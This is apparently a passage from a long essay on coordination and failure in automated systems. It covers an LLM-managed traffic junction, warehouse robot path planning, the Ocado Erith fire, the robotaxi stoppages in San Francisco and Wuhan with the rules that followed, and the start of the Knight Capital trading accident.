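Lakas and colleagues used a large language model as the manager, in a system that doesn't use reservations. Every 30 seconds the model receives a description of the traffic on each approach, including the leading cars' intended turns, the queues and any emergency vehicles. It then gives each approach one of three instructions: go, give way, or share the junction with a conflicting approach at reduced speed. A conventional program turns these instructions into speeds. Because the model takes a second or two to respond, the system stores its instructions and reuses them in similar situations.

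In medium traffic the average delay was 22 seconds, compared with 87 for the version of Dresner and Stone's system and 204 for fixed lights. In heavy traffic the advantage was much smaller, with average delays of 262, 287 and 360 seconds respectively. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and now outdated, so a current model might well do better.

These results don't show how safe the junction is, because Lakas and colleagues did not measure collisions. They also set the optional safety gap between conflicting streams to zero. In a separate test of 67 calls, the model's decisions were 99.3% correct, but the remaining errors matter more because the system stores and reuses answers. In medium traffic, it called the model about 19 times in an hour and reused its answers about 1,584 times. Each answer therefore served some 85 later decisions on average, and a wrong one could be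 repeated just as often.

A separate program, the *watchdog*, is meant to catch such mistakes. It divides the junction into tiles, and if two cars on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres a second. Lakas and colleagues say that this prevents collisions even when the model is wrong, but the timing makes that doubtful. The watchdog checks once a second, and a car at the speed limit travels almost 14 metres in that time, so it can cross the 12-metre-wide junction between two checks. Even if the watchdog detects the car, the simulated cars' normal braking would take about 2.6 seconds to slow it to 2 metres a second.

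The fallback for when the model doesn't respond is also risky. If no answer arrives within 30 seconds, the system signals every approach to go. This never happened in the simulations. By contrast, under Dresner and Stone's protocol, a car that receives nothing from the manager has no reservation and stays out of the junction.

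## Warehouse robots that follow one shared plan

A junction manager reserves space for the few seconds a car spends crossing. In a robotic warehouse, a central program can reserve space for every robot's whole trip, cell by cell and step by step. The robots carry shelves or crates to stations, where people pick out the goods. Unlike cars at speed, they can usually stop and wait, so a late robot doesn't have to cause a crash if the others are alerted in time.

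### Timed routes on a grid

Computer scientists call this planning problem *multi-agent path finding*. The floor is a grid, and at each time step a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. The planner has to find a route for every robot so that no two share a cell or swap cells in the same step. It usually looks for the valid plan with the fewest total steps across all robots, including waits. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

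A common method, *conflict-based search*, first finds each robot's shortest route, ignoring the others. If two robots would meet in a cell at step 5, the program creates two versions of the problem, one barring the first robot from that cell then and the other barring the second. In each version, only the barred robot needs a new route. The program continues with whichever version has the lowest total travel time, splitting it again at each new conflict, until it reaches one without conflicts. The resulting plan has the lowest possible total travel time, but the number of versions can double with every conflict.

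Each step a robot waits adds one to the total, so where two routes cross, the plan with the lowest total often sends the second robot in right behind the first. The program doesn't favor a plan that leaves a gap, even if that plan's total is just as low, because it minimizes the cost equation from the first section without the term for harm.

Suppose the plan puts robot A in a cell at step 5 and robot B there at step 6. If a slipping wheel delays A by one step, A is still in the cell when B arrives. Giving B a new route may not be enough, because the planner fitted other robots' routes around B's old one.

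### Plans that tolerate late robots

Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, built the missing gap into the plan. They call a plan *k-robust* if the robots can follow it without colliding even when each of them loses up to *k* steps along the way. The planner doesn't have to try out every combination of delays, because a plan is *k*-robust exactly when no two robots use the same cell within *k* steps of each other. If *π*ᵢ(*t*) is the cell of robot *i* at step *t*, the plan must never contain

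*π*ᵢ(*t*) = *π*ⱼ(*t* + Δ) for two different robots and any Δ from 0 to *k*

If the plan puts robot A in the cell at step 5, robot B may enter at step 6 when *k* = 0, at step 7 when *k* = 1 and at step 8 when *k* = 2. When *k* = 2, A can run two steps late and occupy the cell at step 7 without blocking B.

At *k* = 2, a cell can take one robot every three steps instead of one every step. If every robot had to pass through the same cell, this would cut throughput by two-thirds. The extra travel that Atzmon and colleagues measured was far smaller.

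| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 8 × 8 grid: total steps | 49 | 51 | 54 |
| Planning time | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.9 s |
| 10 robots, 64 × 64 grid: total steps | 413 | 413 | 414 |
| Planning time | 0.05 s | 0.07 s | 0.08 s |
| 15 robots, warehouse map: total steps | 435.8 | 436.8 | 438.6 |
| Planning time | 1.8 s | 2.1 s | 12.7 s |

At *k* = 2, the added travel is about 10% on the small grid and under 1% on the other two maps. Robots on an uncrowded floor seldom need the same cell at nearly the same time, and they often have another route of equal length. On a video-game map with 43,151 cells and 30 robots, the best 2-robust plan often required exactly as much travel as the best ordinary one.

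Computing time is the more serious drawback. A larger *k* creates more conflicts for the planner to resolve. With 15 robots on a 16 × 16 grid, it solved 49 of 50 problems within five minutes at *k* = 0, 35 at *k* = 2, 8 at *k* = 5 and 1 at *k* = 7. Atzmon and colleagues could compare travel times only for the problems that the planner solved, which were probably the easier ones, so the increases may be larger on a crowded floor. Planners have improved since 2020, and Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues write in *Should I Replan?* (2026) that recent ones can handle thousands of robots if the plan need not be optimal.

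Atzmon and colleagues also measured how often delays forced a change of plan. Each robot had a 10% chance of losing a step at every move, and a rule about taking turns, described below, prevented collisions. With 15 robots, the ordinary plan needed about 2.5 changes per run and the 2-robust plan needed almost none. But trips averaged only about 11 steps, so a typical robot lost just one. Trips on the warehouse map averaged 29 steps, so at the same rate a robot would lose about three, more than the two that *k* = 2 allows over the whole plan.

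*Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises robust planning for requiring a lot of computation and being overly conservative. The data support the first criticism more than the second, at least on open floors. No value of *k* covers a robot that breaks down and stays where it is.

### Keeping the order instead of the times

Robots can also follow a plan without keeping to its timing. In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (2019), Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics kept only the order in which robots use each cell. Their program turns the plan into an *action dependency graph*, which lists every action and the actions that must finish before it can start. If the plan sends robot A through a cell before robot B, B may not set off for that cell until A reports having left it, however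 long that takes.

One of their examples has three robots near a picking station. A fourth, added here, lengthens the queue:

- Robot 1 stands at the station while a worker takes goods from its shelf. It will leave next.
- Robot 2 is in the neighbouring cell and will enter the station after robot 1 leaves.
- Robot 3 will enter robot 2's cell after robot 2 leaves.
- Robot 4 will enter robot 3's cell after robot 3 leaves.

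If the worker takes 20 seconds longer than planned, the robots behind leave later, but none of them collide. If they had kept to the clock, robot 2 would have driven into robot 1. But if robot 1's motor fails at the station, its report never comes, so robots 2, 3 and 4 never move. Robots elsewhere keep moving until they need a cell that these four occupy, and then they wait too. The rule has prevented every collision, but it has no way to end the wait. Hönig and colleagues assume that a robot "will eventually finish its action".

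They tested the method in a simulated warehouse with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 stations, and no robots collided. Over the first 500 seconds, the stations were in use 24% of the time, compared with 9% under a simpler method in which all 50 robots wait at every step for the slowest one. Order-based execution keeps the stations much busier because a late robot delays only the robots that depend on it. It also keeps a small buffer, since a robot enters a cell only after the previous one has left it completely. This rule prevents four robots from circling in a 2 × 2 block, with each moving into the cell that the next is leaving, so the planner has to avoid such moves.

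The program relies on the robots' reports, so if a robot reports that it has left a cell while it is still there, the program lets the next robot enter. Hönig and colleagues' robots also check for obstacles independently, a safeguard that the cars in Dresner and Stone's junction ignored. A robot that detects an unexpected obstacle stops, discards its queued actions and alerts the planner. In a test with six real robots and six simulated ones, Hönig and colleagues slowed one robot and placed a virtual obstacle on the floor, and again had no collisions. They did not test false reports or robots that drive against instructions.

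### Reordering and replanning

Keeping to the planned order can delay robots unnecessarily. If robot 1 is due to cross first but stalls before it reaches the crossing, robot 2 has to wait even though the crossing is empty. Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2023) address this in *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* by repeatedly revising the order while the robots are moving. Zahrádka and colleagues explain that one way to do this is to pair each "A before B" rule with its reverse and use an optimization program to choose between them. Letting robots through in order of arrival needs less computation, but this order may not be the best.

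Reordering would let robot 2 pass a crossing that robot 1 has not yet reached, but it can't help if robot 1 has broken down on the crossing, because every robot keeps its original route. The fleet then needs *replanning*, which can send robots along different cells. A new route isn't enough in the picking-station example, where robot 2 has to deliver its shelf at the cell that robot 1 is blocking, so robot 2 also needs another station.

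Atzmon and colleagues compared waiting with replanning for 20 robots on an 8 × 8 grid, starting from a plan with no built-in gaps. The table shows the total number of steps until all robots arrived.

| Chance of losing a step at each move | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the other robots wait too | 111 | 128 | 521 |
| Robots keep the planned order | 108 | 111 | 128 |
| New plan after every delay | 108 | 108 | 111 |
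| Computing time for the new plans | 0.01 s | 0.25 s | 27 s |

When delays are rare, keeping the order works almost as well as replanning and needs almost no computing. When delays are frequent, replanning saves 17 steps out of 128, but the step counts don't include the 27 seconds of computing. If all 20 robots stood still during the computing, they would lose 540 robot-seconds.

Hönig and colleagues avoid the standstill by planning ahead. While their planner computed a new plan, which took 15 seconds on average, the robots carried out a frozen stretch of the old one. The drawback is that the new plan cannot change that stretch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Planning and Execution in Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities*, object that the robots also have to wait for one another at the end of the stretch, so one late robot can hold up the rest.

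Zhang and colleagues' system commits the robots to a few steps at a time. Before each new stretch, it runs a quick simulation that includes any moves late robots still have to make, then plans from where the robots should end up. In one version, robots with fewer delays choose their next cell first, so a late robot no longer holds up punctual ones merely because the plan put it ahead of them. In simulations where robots stopped at random for an unknown time, the system completed up to three times as many tasks as simpler ways of handling delays, though every delay in the model eventually ended.

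A new plan may be no better than the old one, or even identical to it. Zahrádka and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how much time replanning would save, using measurements such as the number of waiting robots and the longest current delay. Their data came from 12,000 simulated experiments in which a moving obstacle delayed the fleet. By replanning only when the network predicted a worthwhile saving, they recovered up to 94.6% of the time that replanning could have saved. The predicted saving doesn't account for the time the planner takes to run, so an operator with a slow planner would need to set a higher threshold. Repairing the old plan isn't necessarily easier than replanning. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) cites early work showing that reusing a plan can be harder than computing one from scratch.

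### Closing off part of the floor

When a robot breaks down or drops its load, operators may not know whether the area around it is safe. European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, and in practice one local fault can halt the entire fleet. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, simulated a narrower response called a *dead zone*. The system closes a small rectangle of cells, prevents any robot inside from leaving, and lets the others continue.

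Ogorelysheva and colleagues tried two ways of handling robots whose routes cross the closed area. In the basic version, these robots drive into the area, stop there and are out of service. In the other version, they drive around it. A detour makes a robot early or late for the rest of its trip, so it could run into a robot that was never near the fault. The researchers proved that this cannot happen if, from the start, all robots stay far enough apart. The ring around a one-cell closed area has 8 cells, and a detour puts a robot at most 8 cells away from its planned position. Two robots can each be off by 8, so they need to be at least 17 cells apart. For a closed area of 3 × 3 cells, the ring has 16 cells and the minimum distance is 33.

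Each test consisted of 30 simulated runs with 15 robots on a 50 × 50 grid. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a fault in the first third. The table gives the approximate number of jobs finished.

| Response to the fault | Minimum distance between robots, in cells | Jobs, one-cell zone | Jobs, 3 × 3 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire fleet stops | No extra spacing | 50 | 50 |
| Affected robots stop in the zone | No extra spacing | 210 | 210 |
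| Robots drive around, proven spacing | 17 or 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Robots drive around, about half of that | 9 or 17 | 120 | 75 |
| Robots drive around, about a quarter | 4 or 8 | 160 | 125 |

The spacing proven to be safe leaves room for only about 5 of the 15 robots at once, or 2 or 3 with the larger zone. The fleet would therefore do roughly a third of the work or less, even on days without a fault. Half that spacing produced no collisions in any test, although nobody has proved it safe. With a quarter of the spacing, 3% of the runs with 25 robots (one in 30) had a collision.

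Stopping one or two robots in the zone is the least disruptive response if the operator can spare them. Ogorelysheva and colleagues suggest that the wide spacing may suit remote sites where robots are hard to replace. The basic version still carries some risk because its guarantee does not cover collisions inside the closed area, so a second robot that enters a one-cell zone could hit the first.

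The comparison also makes the emergency stop look worse than it should, because the simulated fleet never restarts. Fifteen robots together normally finish about 0.22 jobs per step, and the basic dead zone reduced the total by 10 to 16 jobs. A full stop would have lost no more jobs than that if staff could clear it within about 50 to 70 steps, roughly the time one robot takes to finish a job.

Apart from the fault, the simulated robots also move exactly on time. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices*, warn that tests with perfectly timed robots may overestimate performance or point to the wrong design. They built a simulator that can run thousands of warehouse vehicles with realistic acceleration and communication delays. Ogorelysheva and colleagues have not tested dead zones under such conditions,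 though they did try up to 100 robots on larger grids and saw no new trends.

### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Robots there move on a large grid and collect goods for customers' orders. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), a collision between three of them caused the fire.

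London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) says that about 800 staff had left the building before the brigade arrived and that there were no reports of injuries. Fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. The brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the "deep seated" fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later. Its notice, last updated that morning, lists the cause as under investigation, so the explanation that robots collided rests on the company's account.

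Ocado estimated that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but the disruption was much wider. The site handled around 150,000 orders a week, according to The Grocer, and Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that customers had orders cancelled. Ocado described the site as operational from 18 July, when staff were using it to deliver orders. The first orders assembled there after the fire went out the following week, and on 26 July the company was still working to restore normal service. Other Ocado warehouses filled orders in the meantime, but the fire still helped slow the company's sales growth in the second half of the year, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure*.

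An earlier fire, in February 2019, destroyed Ocado's robotic warehouse in Andover, which handled more than 30,000 orders a week. The Independent's *Ocado slumps to £215m losses after fire destroys robot warehouse* put the cost at £94.1 million. Ocado reviewed its fire safety that year, and it credits its fire measures, many of which it introduced after the review, with containing the fire at Erith. That is plausible, although a hundred firefighters also helped contain it.

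Neither Ocado's statement nor the brigade's notice explains why the three robots collided. A planning error, a lost message or a broken wheel could have caused the collision, so the fire is not evidence that Ocado had scheduled its robots too tightly. It does show that a collision can cause damage that traffic rules don't limit, because cells that are separate in the plan share one building and can burn together. InternetRetailing reports that Ocado later said it had upgraded to a new series of robots that would prevent a fire from the same cause.

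## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis need far less coordination than warehouse robots, because each car drives with its own sensors and computer and nobody plans its movements cell by cell. But the cars in a fleet share software, a data connection and a small staff who help when a car's software can't decide what to do. In San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped on the same evening because too many of them needed the staff at once. Many cars also stopped on a single evening in Wuhan in March 2026, apparently because they lost the data connection.

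A company can run many cars with few people by sharing *remote assistants* among the cars. The assistants look at a car's situation from a distance and send advice about the safest thing to do, but they don't steer. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the San Francisco service, had about 70 assistants for about 3,000 cars across the United States in March 2026, or about one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This arrangement works well as long as few cars need help at the same time.

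### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car first sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

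Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits. The times below come from that filing, except for the start and peak of the power cut, which come from PG&E via Smart Cities Dive (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | A significant power cut begins, and peaks about two hours later |
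| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told city supervisors that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

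Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and the cars in the area averaged about two each. Waymo points out that not all the stops were related to dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic.

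At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, SFCTA reports, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

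Waymo's explanation is that the cars' assistants were answering during the blackout but had fallen behind. Some experts had at first suspected that the blackout knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from the assistants.

### How the requests piled up

Waymo's filing does not include the number of requests or how long they took to answer, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. On a normal day, 50 arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. During a blackout, 100 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 40 requests a minute. If the assistants take requests in order, the newest car's wait in minutes is the number of requests in the queue divided by 60.

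| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 15 | 600 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 20 minutes |

The waits get longer every minute even though the assistants work as fast as ever. The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 50 a minute after half an hour, the assistants shorten the queue by only 10 requests a minute and need another two hours to clear it. If somebody notices the surge after 5 minutes and immediately gets requests back to 50 a minute, the queue is gone 20 minutes later. Enough staff to handle 100 requests a minute would have prevented the queue, but they would be idle half the time on a normal day.

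A real queue would level off sooner than the one in the table. A car waiting at a junction sends no requests about other junctions, so the queue can't be much longer than the number of cars, which was 829 in San Francisco. But by the time the queue levels off, much of the fleet is standing still.

The order in which assistants answer the cars' requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three cars are lined up at a dark signal, answering the third doesn't help until the first has moved. An assistant who treats each car as a separate case can't see this. Smith suspected that companies in general have poor systems for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Bad sorting can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He was speculating,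 but his suspicion fits Waymo's later statement to the city's supervisors, at a hearing in March 2026, that it was creating a kind of triage for operational problems.

The cars did fairly well at individual crossings. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, they made about 23 long stops for every 100 signals they crossed. One hesitant car is a nuisance to the drivers behind it, but the 829 cars together averaged 145 long stops an hour over 11 hours, in a part of the city where traffic was already in trouble. The hourly rate was presumably far higher around 5 pm.

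### The decision to keep driving

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. He said the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

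Waymo's timeline supports much of this. The power had been off for almost four hours when the requests surged, and the company went on offering rides for nearly another hour. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that Waymo didn't cancel trips at once because it tries to get riders to their destinations. PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return also contributed to the delay. An earlier suspension would not have emptied the streets immediately, because cars returning to the depot also have to cross junctions where the signals are out.

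The software still contributed, because one of its rules determines when a car sends a request. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule stayed the same as the fleet grew, and eventually a large blackout produced more requests than the staff could handle. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, dismissed the idea that nobody could have foreseen this, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

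Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. The company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

The alert takes almost no effort, and the hypothetical queue shows how much an early start can help. Reducing confirmation checks has a drawback, because each check gives a person an independent look at the junction. A car that drives on "more decisively", as Waymo puts it, does so without that check. This may well be the right choice at a four-way stop, where traffic is slow and a stationary car also causes trouble, but it means Waymo is relieving the queue partly by relying more on the cars' automated decisions. The regional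 marking also creates a new shared dependency, since a wrong entry would affect every car in the area.

In the next large stoppage, on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). More assistants would not have helped, and crews had to tow away several cars that had run out of charge.

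### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Much less is certain about the stoppage in Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu has its largest fully driverless taxi operation, Apollo Go. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a notice the next morning, police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause. They said that the passengers had got out safely, no one was injured and the investigation was continuing. The usual figure of about 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a news video, whom Reuters quoted as saying that at least 100 were affected.

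Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that cars stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway, that some stayed there for over half an hour, and that other vehicles hit them from behind. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of rear-ended cars. Such collisions are compatible with the police statement, since a rear-end collision doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

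数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, gives the most definite explanation. According to this account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The explanation is plausible because it accounts for so many cars stopping together, and because a customer service agent had told one passenger that there was a "network fault". But no official finding has confirmed it, and a faulty software update or a wrong command from a server could have looked much the same from the street.

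By early September 2026, Baidu had published neither the cause of the Wuhan stoppage nor the changes it had made, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An official at Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April that a public notice would give the results. New passenger terms appeared on 18 August, listing network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts among the known risks that a customer accepts by ordering a ride.

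Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. About four months later, in early August, the cars returned to the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang, three districts away from the busiest parts of the city. Customers in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian placed orders and waited a long time without getting a car.

China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving on 29 April, which held up fleet expansions and new pilot programmes at other companies too, according to *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorisations were in force again by late July.

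### Why stopping is safe for one car and harmful for a hundred

According to AVSC (2023), an industry group's guide to remote assistance, the standard response when a self-driving car meets conditions it can't handle is to reach a *minimal risk condition*. In practice, this often means stopping. For one car in a city street, stopping is usually sensible because a stationary car can't run into anybody, other drivers go round it, and somebody soon comes to move it.

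All of that depends on the other cars still working. If a hundred cars stop, some block the detours around the others, and some block the crews coming to move them. Recovery crews also run short. Suppose a company has ten crews and each needs half an hour per car. They would clear a single stopped car in half an hour, but the last of a hundred would stay in place for five hours, and any ambulance that needed its lane would have to find another way.

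Where cars stop matters as much as how many stop. Even one car standing in a main lane of an expressway is dangerous, as the reported collisions in Wuhan suggest. Smith has argued for years that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a car can't meet it by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. He would arguably assign a system that does this to a lower level of automation. A Level 4 car has to cope by itself within its limits, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

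A car that has lost only its connection still has working brakes, steering and sensors. It could leave the expressway at the next exit, pull onto the shoulder, or finish the trip. Dresner and Stone's rule is a simpler version of the same idea, since it makes cars without a reservation wait outside the junction rather than in it. But driving on is risky because the company can't warn or recall a car it has lost contact with, and a broken connection may be a symptom of a larger fault on board. If a hundred cars lose their connection at the same time, they also need a hundred places to go. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

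### New rules in China and California

The June 2026 draft of a Chinese safety standard addressed the failure that the press described in Wuhan. Under the draft, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The ministry in charge had already published a version for comment in February, so the standard was not simply a reaction to Wuhan.

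The authorities issued the final standard on 30 July 2026 as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. It is mandatory for passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, apart from automated parking. Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) reports that the standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and that it specifies when a car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. The sentence about coping locally comes from the June draft, and the final wording may differ.

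Shanghai has gone further on staffing. Under rules in force since 30 October 2026, a company must send someone to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer for each car, or one for every three with special approval. Even at one for every three, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty, about 14 times the number of Waymo's assistants. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so the jobs differ, but the comparison gives an idea of what this kind of slack costs. Paying for that many officers would use up much of the saving from taking the drivers out of the cars.

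California's new rules concentrate on emergency services. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies that don't comply risk permit restrictions or suspension.

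The 30-second limit comes from a 2024 state law, so it too predates the stoppage it seems to address. It would have spared the dispatcher the 53 minutes on hold, but it covers calls from people and doesn't shorten the cars' own queue. The order to leave an area helps only if the cars can move, and a car that is waiting for an assistant's answer or has lost its connection may not be able to.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings say that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff. The law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author have proposed that regulators make companies take part in simulated emergencies. Simulation seems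 the most useful of these ideas because it would test the staff, software and telephone lines together. The San Francisco cars had handled dark traffic signals well enough in smaller power cuts, and the trouble appeared only when all three came under strain on the same evening.

### The ordinary crash record

Despite these stoppages, Waymo's cars have a good record in everyday traffic. The company says that in San Francisco they have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims that its data show the cars are already making roads safer in the cities it serves. These figures are the company's own, but they cover a large number of miles.

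If the 88% figure is right, Waymo's cars would have 12 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Stoppages over that distance would have to lead to 88 equally serious incidents before the fleet did as much harm as the drivers it replaced, and there are no reports of anything close to that in San Francisco. A city that banned the cars because of the blackout would probably have more injuries.

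Crash statistics do leave out some of the harm, such as an ambulance reaching a patient 40 minutes late or a house burning a little longer. They also cover only the conditions the cars have met so far. After the blackout, Koopman asked, "What if this had been an earthquake?" No amount of ordinary driving can show what would happen then. The signals, the mobile network and the roads might all fail together, while ambulances needed the streets clear.

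The same comparison isn't possible for Wuhan. Baidu reports that Apollo Go's cars have driven more than 350 million kilometres, over 240 million of them without anyone at the wheel, but these figures don't include crash rates.

Waymo can at least partly reduce the risk of another stoppage without worsening its crash record. Adding assistants, suspending service earlier or stopping cars in better places would not change everyday driving. Cutting the number of confirmation checks is the only change that might affect crashes, and counting collisions at dark traffic signals before and after the update would show whether it does.

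## Automated trading: Knight Capital, flash crashes and AI traders

A stock exchange matches orders to buy with orders to sell, but nobody plans the market's movements as a whole. Each trader decides alone what to trade and when, and most of them are competing. The market can still be tightly coupled because computers place orders in a tiny fraction of a second, so an error can reach many firms before anyone reads an alert. Traders also watch the same prices, and one firm's sale can prompt others to sell. The price then falls further if fewer buyers are waiting, and at any given moment there may be few.

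An exchange keeps waiting orders in an *order book*. Suppose buyers have placed orders for 1,000 shares each at $10.00, $9.90 and $9.80. Selling 3,000 shares at once fills all three orders and pushes the price down to $9.80, while selling 1,000 an hour may get close to $10.00 each time because new buyers arrive in between. The waiting orders are the market's slack, which traders call *liquidity*. Much of it comes from *market makers*, firms that offer both to buy and sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. Anything they hold can lose value, so they try not to hold much for long.

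In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a market as an information-processing system. Each trader only wants a profit, but together they produce prices that reflect most of what is known and so help to coordinate the market. Hall worries that a market, like an ecosystem, can become so efficient that it has no reserves left to absorb a shock. The ecosystem comparison is only an analogy, and the accidents of 2010, 2012 and 2022 are better evidence.

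### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent out millions of unintended orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

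The program was a router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send ten orders for 100. It has to count the shares as it gets them so that it stops at 1,000. The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
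2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, and nobody tested it again.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.

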